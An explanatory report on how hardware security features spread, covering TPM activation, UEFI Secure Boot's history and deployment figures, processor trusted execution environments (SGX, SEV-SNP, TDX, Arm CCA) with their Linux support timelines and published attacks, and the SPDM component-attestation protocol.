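How a disabled TPM can be turned on depends on the PC's firmware. Many PCs with TPM 1.2 required someone to enable it at the machine and could not be switched on by a remote update. Enabling it on 10,000 such PCs, at five minutes each, would have taken a company more than 800 hours. A vendor could in principle issue new firmware with the 2011 interface, but would have to write and test it for models already sold.

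Software can set an owner password and create working keys at any time. It can also correct false reports of a missing certificate. Call4Cloud's *Ready For Attestation* describes a Windows PC that reported its endorsement certificate missing when it was present, apparently because a maintenance task had not run. If the certificate really is missing, the manufacturer can issue one later, provided that it recorded the module's public key at the factory. If it kept no record, as at IBM in 2002, a software update cannot recreate one, but a company can still read the keys from PCs it holds and keep its own list. A remote checker that has never handled the PC cannot do this, because it cannot tell a genuine module's key from one that an impostor made in software.

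If a TPM works but nobody checks its reports, putting it to use requires no new hardware. Manufacturers can publish approved hashes for machines they sold years ago. If those machines' firmware measures start-up correctly, a bank or employer can start checking their quotes as soon as it has the hashes.

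## UEFI Secure Boot, from the 2011 specification to default-on PCs and servers

UEFI Secure Boot is a firmware check that lets a computer start only software signed with an accepted key. UEFI, the Unified Extensible Firmware Interface, is a standard for the firmware that starts a computer and hands control to the operating system. It replaced the BIOS, which PCs had used since the 1980s. Microsoft required certified Windows 8 PCs to ship with Secure Boot switched on, and the first went on sale in October 2012, about 18 months after the Secure Boot specification came out. By then, PC makers had been selling computers with TPMs for ten years, but most of the TPMs were switched off.

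### The keys and the startup check

The PC maker loads four sets of keys and lists into the computer's flash memory at the factory. *Securing Network-Booting Linux Systems at the Example of bwLehrpool and bwForCluster NEMO* (2024) and Microsoft's guide for manufacturers describe them in similar terms:

- The platform key (PK) is the root of trust for Secure Boot. It usually belongs to the PC maker, and its holder can change the key exchange keys.
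- The key exchange keys (KEK) belong to companies that may change the two lists below. Microsoft requires one of its own keys here.
- The signature database (db) lists accepted signers, along with the hashes of individual programs that may run.
- The forbidden signatures database (dbx) lists signers and hashes that the firmware must reject.

A software company signs the hash of its program, and the firmware checks that signature before the program runs. For a program x with a valid signature from signer s, the rule is roughly:

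run x only if (H(x) ∈ db or s ∈ db) and H(x) ∉ dbx and s ∉ dbx

H is the hash function, ∈ means "is on the list" and ∉ means "is not on the list". A program that appears on both lists does not run. At startup, the firmware applies the rule several times:

1. The PC maker's own firmware starts. Secure Boot does not check this code, so the maker has to protect it separately, for instance by making the PC accept only signed firmware updates.
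2. The firmware checks that nobody has tampered with the lists.
3. It looks for drivers stored on add-in cards, such as a graphics card, and tests each one. It doesn't load a driver that fails.
4. It tests the bootloader. If the Windows bootloader fails, the firmware tries a backup copy and then the PC maker's recovery procedure.
5. The bootloader takes over, and the UEFI check ends. The operating system has to check its own core and drivers.

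Each test took 3.6 to 15.6 milliseconds in 2011, according to *UEFI Ecosystem Update*, a talk by Xiong and Mangefeste, engineers from Intel and Microsoft.

Secure Boot is separate from measured boot, the TPM-based process that records a hash of each program before it runs. In the earlier example of the stolen laptop, the thief's altered bootloader ran, and the TPM then withheld the disk key. Secure Boot would have stopped that bootloader from running, because changing the file invalidates its signature. But Secure Boot accepts any version with a valid signature, including an old one with a known flaw. *UEFI Memory Forensics* (2025) describes how the BlackLotus malware used such a bootloader to get past the check. Measured boot would have recorded the switch to a different version.

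Secure Boot and measured boot can be used together or separately. *UEFI as the Converged Firmware Infrastructure* (Wei, 2012) stresses that measured boot does not judge whether a program is trustworthy. An outside checker does that, using a list of approved hashes. Secure Boot does not need a new entry for every version, because a signer's certificate in db covers all the programs the signer releases later. The PC maker can therefore set up the check once, at the factory, without knowing which software the owner will install.

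### From EFI to Windows 8

The underlying firmware took much longer to develop than Secure Boot did. Wei, who was Hewlett-Packard's chief UEFI architect, traces it to 1995, when HP and Intel needed a way to start servers built on Intel's new Itanium processor without the limits of the BIOS. Intel called the project the Intel Boot Initiative and later the Extensible Firmware Interface (EFI). In 2005, eleven companies formed the UEFI Forum to turn EFI into an industry standard.

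Phoenix, a firmware company, started the UEFI Forum's discussion of secure boot. A subcommittee defined the basic design in version 2.3 of the UEFI specification, and Microsoft contributed further functions for version 2.3.1. One of these functions lets a key holder add an entry to a list without replacing the whole list. Another uses timestamps to stop an attacker from restoring an old list. Xiong and Mangefeste date the release of version 2.3.1 to April 11, 2011.

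On September 22, 2011, Microsoft announced that its certification program would ensure that Windows 8 systems shipped with Secure Boot on (Kolakowski, 2011, *Microsoft's Windows 8 Security Includes UEFI Secure Boot*). That November, Randal (2011) wrote that no hardware had yet shipped with the feature. Windows 8 went on sale on October 26, 2012. According to Microsoft's *Secure Boot*, certified x86 (Intel-compatible) PCs had to have Secure Boot on by default, accept any bootloader that Microsoft had signed, let users add their own signatures, and let users turn Secure Boot off.

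The 18 months are counted from the first release of version 2.3.1, but PC makers had to meet a corrected edition, Errata C. Doran and Mangefeste's *Microsoft Windows 8 Firmware Developments and Intel Platforms* still presented that edition as new in September 2012, so PC makers must have been building products while the forum was still correcting the text.

Three conditions made this possible. The first was that UEFI firmware was already common. Wei reports that more than half of the Intel-architecture computers shipped worldwide in 2010 had it. HP began putting it in business notebooks in 2008 and in desktops in late 2010. Most of these PCs still started Windows through a compatibility support module (CSM), which imitates the old BIOS. Their makers had to add the new check and stop using the CSM, but did not have to replace the firmware entirely.

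Secure Boot also needed no new silicon. The code runs on the main processor, and Xiong and Mangefeste called for at least 64 kilobytes of storage for the keys and lists. Secure Boot took up only 33 of the specification's 2,214 pages, by Wei's count, and firmware developers could start from an open-source implementation of UEFI. Manufacturers could therefore add it without waiting for the next processor design.

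The last condition was a signer that almost every PC could accept. The UEFI Forum decided against running a signing service because of cost and legal liability. Microsoft offered to do it through Winqual, its existing certification system, which already served more than 11,000 companies, and charged nothing per signature. Since most new PCs ran Windows, their makers had to accept Microsoft's signatures anyway. A graphics card maker could get one signature from Microsoft and expect its driver to load on nearly all new PCs.

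These conditions let PC makers move quickly, but Microsoft's requirement best explains why they shipped Secure Boot turned on. TPMs were also common in business PCs, but makers shipped them turned off.

### The dispute with Linux developers

Linux developers feared that the new PCs would run only Windows. Matthew Garrett, who worked on Linux at Red Hat, learned of the Windows 8 rule at a conference in 2011 (Edge, 2012, *LSS*) and blogged about it that September. Microsoft replied two days later that Secure Boot was a UEFI standard, not a Windows 8 feature, according to jathanism's notes on a later Garrett talk (*The Secure Boot Journey*). Secure Boot was part of the UEFI specification, but Microsoft had decided that certified PCs must ship with it turned on.

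Linux developers considered asking PC makers to install a key for Linux as well, but they would have had to agree on who controlled it and who could sign software with it. Wei also objected that the flash memory was too small to hold a key for every group that might want to sign its own software. Garrett, blogging as mjg59, concluded that only Microsoft's key was effectively guaranteed to be on every PC. Developers could use Microsoft's signing service after buying a certificate that proved their identity and accepting Microsoft's legal terms.

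Linux developers settled on a small program called shim, which the firmware accepts because Microsoft has signed it. Shim then checks the next bootloader against keys that the Linux developers or the PC's owner control. Linux developers can therefore release new versions without waiting for Microsoft to sign each one.

Each smaller Linux project would still have needed Microsoft to sign a copy of shim containing its key. Garrett adapted code from the Linux company Suse to solve this. LWN's *Garrett* (2012) reports that the new version showed a menu when it found an unfamiliar key, and the user could choose to trust it. *SoK* (2023), a survey of UEFI security, calls keys added this way Machine Owner Keys. According to TrueSatan's *Matthew Garrett Makes Available Secure Bootloader For Linux Distros*, Garrett released a signed shim for general use around the start of December 2012. This was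 about five weeks after the release of Windows 8.

Owners of x86 PCs could also turn Secure Boot off. But Microsoft's *Secure Boot Overview* states that certified devices running Windows RT, the version of Windows 8 for Arm processors, had to be built so that nobody could disable Secure Boot. Buyers of those devices were therefore much closer to the situation Linux developers had feared.

The dispute affected Secure Boot less than the earlier one had affected the TPM. Owners had to opt in to the TPM, whereas Microsoft let owners of x86 PCs opt out of Secure Boot. Microsoft's rule protected people who never opened their firmware settings and still let others install another operating system. Its drawback was that most Linux projects came to depend on a signature from Microsoft, a competitor.

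### PCs that missed the change

Installing Windows 8 on an older PC did not add Secure Boot. Microsoft offered the upgrade for PCs that lacked the feature, and Doran and Mangefeste listed no supported way to move a Windows 7 installation from BIOS mode to UEFI mode. A clean installation of Windows 8 also left the PC without Secure Boot if it stayed in BIOS mode.

Some newer PCs also ran without the check. Microsoft lists Secure Boot support only for Windows 8 and later, so a company that put Windows 7 on a new PC generally had to turn Secure Boot off, and a later upgrade to Windows 10 could leave it off. Microsoft's certification rules barred software from controlling Secure Boot so that malware could not disable it, but this also generally prevents a Windows update from enabling it. The owner has to turn it on in the firmware menu, as with early TPMs.

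To enable Secure Boot on a PC that starts in BIOS mode, the owner must first disable the CSM and may also need to convert the disk before Windows can start in UEFI mode. A mistake can leave the PC unable to start, so a company with thousands of working machines has a reason to wait until it replaces them.

Windows 8.1 displayed "Secure Boot isn't configured correctly" on affected desktops. Microsoft then released a patch that removed the message without requiring owners to turn on Secure Boot.

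According to *Securing the Linux Boot Process*, by Hagl, Mann and Pirker, Intel planned to end support for the Compatibility Support Module (CSM) by 2020. PCs without the CSM cannot fall back to BIOS mode, but their owners may still be able to disable Secure Boot. Windows 11 officially requires a PC that is capable of Secure Boot, but does not require Secure Boot to be on, according to PC Gamer.

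### Servers and virtual machines

Windows Server has supported Secure Boot since its 2012 version, but Microsoft did not make it the default for new servers until 2021. Redmondmag's *Microsoft To Require TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot* (2020) reports that x86 servers on sale in 2020 typically already offered it as an option.

The new requirement had three limits. It applied only to server models introduced after January 1, 2021, so makers could keep selling older models, according to Microsoft's announcement. It covered only certification for the next version of Windows Server, which went on sale in September 2021. And Secure Boot had to be on only if the maker had preinstalled that version (Sandy_Arthur, 2020, *Windows Server vNext LTSC base Requirements changes related to Security*). A server sold with Linux or without an operating system could still arrive with Secure Boot off. Redmond Channel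 Partner (2021) confirmed in December that the requirement had taken effect, but this does not establish that most new servers shipped with Secure Boot on.

A virtual machine is a computer imitated in software, and one physical server can run many. A virtual machine's firmware is also software, so its owner can add Secure Boot without buying hardware. Microsoft's 2021 requirements also covered virtual machines on Hyper-V, its system for hosting them. But an old virtual machine can move from one server to the next with its BIOS-mode setup intact, so replacing servers does not necessarily bring Secure Boot to the systems running on them.

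### How many machines have it switched on

Most devices made since 2012 support Secure Boot and shipped with it enabled, according to Microsoft's *Secure Boot Certificate updates*. The page gives no percentage, and the setting may have changed since a device was sold. The share of devices with Secure Boot enabled has been measured only for particular groups of users.

The best dated figure for Secure Boot use comes from the publisher EA's public trial of *Battlefield 6* in August 2025. EA does not let PC players run the game without Secure Boot. In an update on the game's anti-cheat measures, EA_Leeuw reported that the share of players with Secure Boot on rose from 62.5 to 92.5 percent during the trial. If the same people played throughout, four out of five of those who had it off turned it on within weeks. But some players probably gave up, which would also have raised the percentage. If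 nobody had changed the setting, nearly a third of the original players would have had to leave to produce the same rise.

After the game's launch that autumn, only 1.5 percent of its PC players could not enable Secure Boot, so most of the players who had it off already owned suitable hardware. Gamers are not typical PC users, though, because they tend to have newer PCs, and those who build their own are less likely to start with the settings Microsoft requires of PC makers.

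FirmGuard, a company that sells firmware security tools, checked tens of thousands of business computers and found up to 15 percent in BIOS mode and up to 20 percent with Secure Boot disabled. These figures imply that Secure Boot was on in at least 80 percent of the computers if the second group includes the first, and in at least 65 percent if the groups are separate. The figures are undated, FirmGuard's customers may not be typical, and the company benefits from finding problems.

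Figures for Windows versions are newer and cover more machines, but they only show which PCs could use the feature:

| Date | Population | Windows 11 | Windows 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Over 8 million Windows devices, mainly in businesses | 60.1% | Not given separately |
| May 2026 | Users in the game store Steam's survey | 67.74% | 25.63% |
| July 2026 | Windows devices monitored by Lansweeper | Not given | 16.9% |

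The first row is from *Is Your Business Ready for Windows 11?* (Dochy, 2025), written for Lansweeper, which makes software for tracking a company's computers. Neowin's *Valve* (2026) reports the Steam figures, and SC Media's *Windows 10 devices carry 3 times the risk of Windows 11* (2026) gives the newest figures. By May 2026, more than 93 percent of Steam's surveyed users had a version of Windows that supports Secure Boot, and only 0.07 percent still used Windows 7. Lansweeper found that few of the remaining Windows 10 devices failed the hardware requirements for Windows 11. Old hardware and Windows 7 can therefore explain only a small part of the gap by 2026, at least in these groups. Unchanged firmware settings probably explain more.

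Steam's opt-in hardware survey may later provide a broader count. It began recording whether participants had Secure Boot on in September 2025, according to TweakTown's *Steam's new beta update adds helpful feature for Secure Boot*.

### Dates for PCs and servers

The date when half of the PCs in use had Secure Boot can only be estimated. If nearly every PC sold from October 2012 had it, sales were steady and PCs lasted five years, that date was around April 2015. If PCs lasted seven years, it was around April 2016. Both dates count PCs with Secure Boot switched off, and both are probably early because some new PCs fell outside Microsoft's certification program.

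| Milestone | New PCs | All PCs in use | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification date | April 2011 | April 2011 | April 2011 |
| First shipment | By October 2012, after at most 18 months | Same as new PCs | No firm date; a common option by 2020 |
| Default-on shipment | October 2012 for certified Windows 8 PCs, after 18 months | Does not apply to older PCs | Required from 2021 for new models with the new Windows Server preinstalled, after nearly 10 years; no date for most new servers |
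| Half of the installed base | Does not apply | About 2015 or 2016, after 4 to 5 years, on the assumptions above | No count |
| Active use | October 2012, when Windows 8 PCs began checking software at every start | No date for half of all PCs; 62.5% of *Battlefield 6* trial players had it on at the start of the trial in August 2025 | No count |

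## Trusted execution environments in processors: SGX, SEV-SNP, TDX and Arm CCA

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that protects code and data even from the machine's operating system or cloud operator. The TPM and Secure Boot can help show that the hospital's distant server started approved software, but whoever runs the server may still be able to read the patient records in its memory. Confidential computing prevents this by running the work inside a TEE.

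Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect an enclave, which is a section of a single program. AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA protect a whole virtual machine. SEV-SNP chips went on sale 14 months after AMD first described the technology, but standard Linux could not host virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP until 42 months after the chips went on sale.

### Enclaves inside a program

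An SGX program reserves part of its own address space for an enclave. *SGX Upstreaming Story* (Sakkinen, 2019), a talk by an Intel engineer, lists the main protections. Other code can enter the enclave only at fixed points, and the processor checks every access and encrypts the enclave's data before it leaves the processor's caches for main memory. These protections keep out the operating system, other programs and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. The operating system can still refuse to run the enclave.

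Suppose the hospital's program has 200,000 lines of code, of which 3,000 handle readable patient records. Its developers could put those 3,000 lines in an enclave, and nothing else on the server would have access to readable records. But they would first have to separate those lines from the rest of the program, and code in an enclave cannot call the operating system directly.

Before sending any records, the hospital checks the enclave by attestation:

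1. The processor hashes the enclave's code and starting data as the operating system loads them.
2. The enclave creates a key pair and asks the processor for a report containing the hash and a fingerprint of the public key.
3. Another enclave on the same machine, supplied by Intel and called the quoting enclave, checks the report and signs it.
4. The hospital checks the signature and the hash, as in the TPM example, and encrypts the records with the public key. Only the enclave has the private key to decrypt them.

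### Protected virtual machines

Protecting a whole virtual machine, called the guest, lets the hospital move its program to the cloud without dividing it. However, the hospital then has to trust the guest's entire operating system. The host is the server and the software that runs the guests.

AMD reached its current design in three steps. Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key, which a small security processor in the chip keeps from the host. SEV leaves the virtual machine's registers, the processor's working storage, readable by the host whenever the virtual machine pauses. SEV-ES (Encrypted State) encrypts the registers too. SEV-SNP (Secure Nested Paging) also protects the integrity of the memory.

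Encryption alone does not protect integrity. Imagine that the hospital's guest keeps a list of authorized staff in memory and deletes a dismissed employee from it. Under plain SEV, a dishonest operator could save the old encrypted page and put it back later. The page would decrypt correctly, because its key and location had not changed, and the employee would be back on the list. SEV-SNP prevents this with a table that records who owns each page of memory and where in the guest it belongs. In simplified form, the processor enforces two rules:

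host may write to page p only if owner(p) = host

guest g may use page p at address a only if owner(p) = g and address(p) = a

*5.19 Merge window, part 1*, a summary of changes to Linux, says that the guest virtual machine can detect whether something outside it has accessed its encrypted memory.

AMD's security processor signs an attestation report on the guest. According to *Confidential Virtualization Host with AMD SEV-SNP*, from the Linux distribution Fedora, the guest's owner can use the report to verify that the guest is running on AMD hardware with SEV-SNP in a given configuration and that it started from a particular firmware build. Fedora had also planned a protected virtual TPM to measure the rest of the guest's startup, but postponed it to a later release.

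Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) encrypt a guest's memory and isolate its registers. A software module running in a special processor mode manages the boundary between host and guest, according to the Linux kernel documentation page *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*. AMD's design has no such module on the main processor. For attestation, the guest puts its report in memory shared with the host, which passes it to a quoting enclave to sign, as a June 2025 Linux kernel change describes. That enclave uses SGX, so TDX depends on Intel's older technology.

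Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) runs protected virtual machines called realms. Older Arm processors separate a normal world from a secure one, and CCA adds two more, root and realm. Linux kernel documentation's *Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* explains that a small program called the Realm Management Monitor (RMM) controls the realms' memory, while the ordinary hypervisor does much of the remaining work. The hardware blocks the hypervisor from reading a realm's memory. Encryption protects data in memory outside the chip, and an extension can give each realm its own key. A realm requests an attestation token from the RMM, which covers the realm's starting contents and the chip and firmware it runs on.

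### Dates for the four technologies

Mainline Linux is the official version of the Linux kernel, from which distributions such as Fedora and Red Hat build their own kernels. The table gives the month each mainline version came out, not the earlier date when developers accepted the code. Intervals start at the first public description because AMD and Arm published their specifications in several drafts.

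| Milestone | SGX | SEV-SNP | TDX | Arm CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public description | June 2013 | January 2020 | September 2020 | March 2021 |
| Full specification | September 2013 | 2020, in draft | September 2020 | RMM 1.0 by 2025; RMM 2.0 still in beta in July 2026 |
| First silicon | 2015, in PCs; about 2 years | March 2021; 14 months | January 2023, selected models; 28 months | By 2026, in Nvidia's Vera; about 5 years |
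| General server availability | April 2021; 94 months | March 2021; 14 months | December 2023; 39 months | No firm date |
| Mainline Linux, guest | February 2021; 92 months | July 2022; 30 months | July 2022; 22 months | January 2025; 46 months |
| Mainline Linux, host | June 2021; 96 months | September 2024; 56 months | July 2025; 58 months | Still under review in August 2026, after 65 months |
| General availability at a large cloud | 2020, Microsoft; about 7 years | July 2022, Microsoft; 30 months | 2024, Google; about 4 years | No firm date |

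For SGX, the guest row gives the first mainline Linux version that could run enclaves at all. The host row gives the first version that let virtual machines use them, which was Linux 5.13 (Phoronix, *Linux 5.13 Bringing Code For Intel SGX Within KVM Guests*).

The specification dates are those of the first usable text, and revisions can follow for years. Intel released the TDX processor specification in September 2020, revised it eight months later and rewrote it completely in August 2026 (Intel, 2026). It revised the separate specification for the TDX module again that November (Intel, 2026).

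### Processor generations explain only some of the wait

SGX reached PCs more than five years before it reached mainstream servers. Intel introduced new generations of mainstream server processors in 2017 and 2019 without SGX. A feature that just misses one generation should arrive with the next, so the release schedule cannot explain why SGX missed two.

Limited memory was a more likely obstacle. Early SGX processors set aside at most 128 megabytes for all the enclaves on a machine, which is enough for passwords and keys but too little for a large database. Server processors released in 2021 raised the limit to hundreds of gigabytes. Microsoft's first generally available SGX machines came a year earlier, in 2020, and used a small-server processor closely related to Intel's PC chips.

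Intel was already removing SGX from PCs by the time mainstream servers got it. Phoronix's *Intel SGX2 Support Poised To Land In Linux 5.20* reports that Intel deprecated SGX in the 11th and 12th generations of its Core processors but kept developing it for servers and clouds. Software that plays Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on a PC relied on SGX, so a newer PC may be unable to play a disc that an older one can. A hardware feature's installed base normally grows as people replace their machines, but the installed base of SGX on PCs now shrinks as they do.

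Intel released TDX directly on server processors, starting with Sapphire Rapids in January 2023, but at first supplied it only through selected cloud companies. Portal Linux Ferramentas' *Intel TDX* (2025), a blog post, also reports that TDX was available on selected Sapphire Rapids models and became broadly available with the next generation, Emerald Rapids, in late 2023. Other buyers therefore had to wait about 11 months longer.

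AMD's security releases matched its processor release schedule more closely. It sold the first chips with SEV in June 2017 and the first with SEV-SNP in March 2021, 45 months and two processor generations later. AMD described SEV-ES in February 2017, before any SEV chip was on sale, so it already knew of at least one weakness in the first design, but too late to wait for a better one. Releasing the incomplete version first let software developers start work, but owners of the 2017 servers could not add SEV-SNP later.

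### Linux support for SGX

According to Sakkinen, Intel first submitted patches to add SGX to Linux in April 2016, the year after the first SGX chips. The patches allowed only enclaves that Intel had approved. Later that year, developers began planning for flexible launch control, which lets the machine's owner decide which enclaves may start. This required a change to the processor, and the first chip with that change, Gemini Lake, came out in December 2017.

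The patches had reached version 22 when Sakkinen gave his talk in 2019. Phoronix's *After Years Of Work With 40+ Revisions, Intel SGX Looks Like It* reports more than 40 rounds of review in all. The code was accepted into Linux on December 14, 2020 (Petkov (2020), *[GIT PULL] x86/SGX for v5.11*), more than four and a half years after the first attempt.

Software support for SGX came later than the processors, partly because of the hardware itself. Mainline Linux supports SGX only on processors with flexible launch control. Most of the chips that introduced SGX in 2015 lack this feature and can never use SGX under mainline Linux, so their owners had to use Intel's separate version of the code. Software support for a governance feature could be delayed in the same way if the feature's first version gave the chipmaker a power that operating-system developers would not accept.

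### Linux support for protected virtual machines

Guest support came much sooner than host support. Mainline Linux could run as a TDX guest from version 5.19, released in July 2022, six months before Intel launched the first processors with TDX. Phoronix's *Initial Intel TDX Enablement Positioned For Linux 5.19* reported that the code would arrive shortly before the hardware. The same version added support for running as an SEV-SNP guest, about 16 months after the first AMD chips with SEV-SNP went on sale.

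The host's side is harder because the host has to give up powers it normally relies on. KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, was written for hosts that could read a guest's memory and move it around. In March 2024, Linux developers released guest_memfd, a new way to hold guest memory that the host cannot read. The host code for SEV-SNP, TDX and CCA all uses guest_memfd, so part of the delay in each case came from waiting for it.

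SEV-SNP's host code then arrived in two parts. Linus Torvalds, the head of the Linux project, merged the first into Linux 6.9 with a message saying that the KVM part would follow in the next version. The KVM part arrived a version late, in 6.11. Phoronix's *Initial AMD SEV-SNP KVM Guest VM Support Merged Into Linux 6.11* reports that AMD had long maintained the code separately while reviewers worked through it. AMD also left features out to get the code accepted, including support for large memory pages, which Roth (2024) dropped from the patches until developers agreed on how guest_memfd should handle such pages.

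TDX host support followed in May 2025, in more than 100 changes totaling about 6,000 lines of code, according to the Linux kernel's *History log of /linux/arch/x86/kvm/vmx/tdx.h*. CNX Software's *Linux 6.16 Release* (2025) lists it as "initial support" in Linux 6.16, which came out that July.

Even then, distributions could not simply enable TDX hosting, because a kernel could include either it or kexec but not both. Kexec is a Linux function that starts a new kernel directly from the running one, and many companies use it to collect information after a crash. Moloney (2025) opened a tracking page for Fedora's work, *Confidential Virtualization Host for Intel TDX*, on July 3, and another developer, Daniel Berrangé, reported the conflict within minutes. *Backport TDX support for KVM*, a change to Red Hat's version of Linux, added the TDX code but left it disabled for the same reason. Fedora's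 tracking page shows that Fedora later took an early copy of the fix and enabled TDX. In June 2026, developers were still merging changes to make kexec and TDX work well together, according to the Linux kernel log.

Those June changes also let a server's owner update the TDX module without restarting the machine and interrupting every customer on it. But Linux does not allow these updates on processors with a particular flaw. Intel will correct the flaw in future designs, so this software improvement again depends partly on newer chips.

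Cloud companies could offer these features before mainline Linux supported them. Microsoft uses its own hypervisor and offered SEV-SNP machines 26 months before Linux 6.11 came out. Google maintains its own version of KVM and offered TDX machines the year before Linux 6.16. The wait for mainline support mattered most to organizations that run ordinary Linux distributions on their own servers, since few of them can maintain thousands of lines of hypervisor code themselves. The cloud dates in the table are the better guide for a rule that covers only the largest cloud companies.

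### Arm CCA in late 2026

Arm announced CCA in March 2021. Arm licenses its processor designs to other companies, so a chip with CCA also needs a customer to adopt a recent enough design and build the rest of the chip around it. The clearest evidence of CCA on a data-center chip is *[linux-nvidia-6.17] Add ARM CCA host support* (ianm-nv, 2026), a set of patches from January 2026 to enable realms on Vera, the processor that Nvidia pairs with its Rubin AI chips. Microsoft says its Cobalt 200 server processor implements CCA, and Fujitsu plans to include it in Monaka, a processor due in 2027.

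Customers cannot necessarily rent a realm on a chip that supports CCA. Nvidia's patches were for its own version of Linux, because mainline Linux could not yet host realms. No large cloud company is known to offer realms as a generally available service, though a company with its own hypervisor could do so without waiting for mainline Linux to support them.

The Linux work began with Poulose (2023), *[RFC] Support for Arm CCA VMs on Linux*, an early version that Arm engineers posted for comment in January 2023. Support for running Linux inside a realm was ready first, and Marinas accepted it in October 2024, in time for Linux 6.13 (Marinas, 2024, *arm64*). *[PATCH v10 00/43] arm64* (Price, 2025) gives the version as 6.14, but 6.13 fits the October date better.

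Host support ran into problems with the specification. In December 2025 the twelfth version of the patches was still written for version 1.0 of the monitor. According to the Linux kernel mailing list's *[PATCH v12 00/46] arm64*, reviewers had found several obstacles to accepting it in that form, so the code would need reworking for version 2.0. For example, version 1.0 managed memory only in 4-kilobyte blocks, while Linux on Arm can use larger ones, so version 2.0 lets the host choose the block size.

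Price (2026), in *[PATCH v13 00/48] arm64*, switched to the new specification in March, while it was still unfinished. By July the patches followed its second beta, except for one change that Price (2026), in *[PATCH v15 00/37] arm64*, left out because Arm was expected to reverse it. Price (2026), in *arm64*, posted version 16 on August 3. Support was no further along in QEMU, a program that many Linux hosts use to create virtual machines. Poirier, in *[RFC v1 00/25] Add Realm support to QEMU-VMM*, offered a first draft with minimal functions, tested on an emulated machine.

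The TPM committee avoided some of these problems for version 2.0 by writing its specification as working code. Arm also had a software implementation of its monitor, but the problems appeared when developers tried to fit the design into an existing hypervisor. A specification that is complete enough to build from may therefore still need a second version before it works with the software that depends on it.

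### Redesign after published attacks

An attack can delay a security feature briefly or by several years, depending on which part of the design failed. In January 2018 researchers told Intel about Foreshadow, an attack that broke the secrecy of SGX enclaves, including the one that signs attestations. Intel had updates for existing processors ready when the researchers published the attack that August.

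Weaknesses in SEV took longer to fix because AMD had to change the processor. In May 2018, "SEVered" showed that a malicious host could obtain a guest's data because SEV did not protect the integrity of the guest's memory. AMD described SEV-SNP, which added this protection, 20 months later, and buyers waited 34 months from the paper's publication for the first chips that had it. The redesign itself may have taken longer than 34 months, since processor designs take years and AMD may have begun some of the work before 2018.

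In October 2025 researchers published three attacks that require physical access to a server's memory: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Together they broke the protection of data in SGX, SEV-SNP and TDX. WireTap and TEE.fail also exposed attestation keys from Intel machines, which someone could use to make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. Intel and AMD responded that their products were not meant to stop attacks of this kind, although Linux kernel documentation describes TDX as protecting guests from "the host and physical attacks".

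SGX lost some of its protection against physical attacks when Intel adapted it for mainstream servers. The early version could detect when someone had altered data in memory or replaced it with an older copy, but the method did not scale beyond small enclaves. Intel dropped it to support the hundreds of gigabytes of enclave memory that servers needed.

No firmware update can fully restore that protection, because the encryption circuits are in the processor. If a chipmaker had begun a redesign in October 2025 and needed the same 34 months as AMD, the first new chips would go on sale in August 2028. For most cloud customers the risk is limited, since an attacker would have to get into the data center. The risk is greater when the machine's owner is the one suspected of cheating, for example by hiding an AI chip's location.

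Of the three causes of delay, attacks added the most time for early buyers of SEV. For SGX on servers, the longest delay came from Intel's choice of which product lines would support it. For SEV-SNP and TDX on ordinary Linux, it came from host software.

### How many machines use them

There appears to be no public count of confidential virtual machines or SGX enclaves in use. AMD and Intel do not report how many of their customers enable the features, and the large cloud companies do not publish the share of their virtual machines that are confidential. Industry surveys record whether a company uses confidential computing at all, so a bank with one trial project can count the same as one that uses it for every workload.

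The share of servers that support these features is easier to estimate. If every AMD server processor sold from March 2021 had SEV-SNP, sales were steady and servers lasted five years, half of the AMD servers in use would have had it by about September 2023. That was a year before mainline Linux could host SEV-SNP guests. On the same assumptions, half of mainstream Intel servers would have had TDX by about June 2026. Both dates are probably somewhat early, because companies kept buying older models.

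Before the feature is used, the server's owner usually still has to enable it in the firmware settings, as with early TPMs, and each customer then has to choose a confidential virtual machine over an ordinary one. A cloud company can enable the feature on thousands of servers at once, so activation is a smaller obstacle for cloud servers than it was for office PCs.

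## SPDM, the protocol by which components prove their identity

A server contains many smaller computers. Each drive, network card and accelerator runs its own firmware, and so does the management controller, a chip that lets administrators monitor and restart the server remotely. A TPM records what the main processor starts, but normally not the firmware running inside a network card. If someone rewrote that firmware on the hospital's server, or swapped the card for a copy, before delivery, the card could steal data while appearing to work normally, because network cards can usually read and write parts of the server's memory directly.

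The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a standard way for one component to request proof of another's identity and a report on its firmware. DMTF, an industry standards body, published version 1.0 in December 2019. Cisco reported using it in servers about two years later, but in October 2026 developers were still trying to get SPDM support for ordinary expansion cards into mainline Linux.

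### How a network card answers a check

DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Architecture* (2019) sets out the order of the messages. When a management controller checks a network card, the exchange runs as follows:

1. Version: the controller asks which versions of SPDM the card supports and picks one that both share.
2. Capabilities: the card lists what it can do, such as whether it can sign its measurements.
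3. Algorithms: the controller lists the algorithms it accepts and the card chooses. If the controller offers SHA-384 and SHA3-384 and the card supports SHA-256 and SHA-384, they use SHA-384.
4. Certificate: the card sends a chain of certificates that links its own key to the manufacturer's root key. The controller can skip this download if it already has the chain.
5. Challenge: the controller sends a random number, and the card returns a signature made with its private key.
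6. Measurements: the card reports hashes of its firmware and settings, and signs them if it is able to.

The signature in step 5 covers the whole conversation up to that point:

signature = Sign(k, H(A ∥ B ∥ C))

Here k is the card's private key, A is the messages from steps 1 to 3, B is the certificate messages, and C is the challenge and the unsigned part of the reply. If an attacker on the wire edits the controller's list in step 3 so that the card chooses a weaker algorithm, the controller and the card have different versions of A, and the signature check fails.

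A correct signature shows that a genuine card answered, but not that later messages come from the same card. An attacker could fit a small device between the card and its slot, pass the challenge through to the genuine card, and then alter later traffic. Version 1.1 fixed this in 2020 by adding secure sessions, in which the two ends agree on secret keys and use them to protect the messages that follow.

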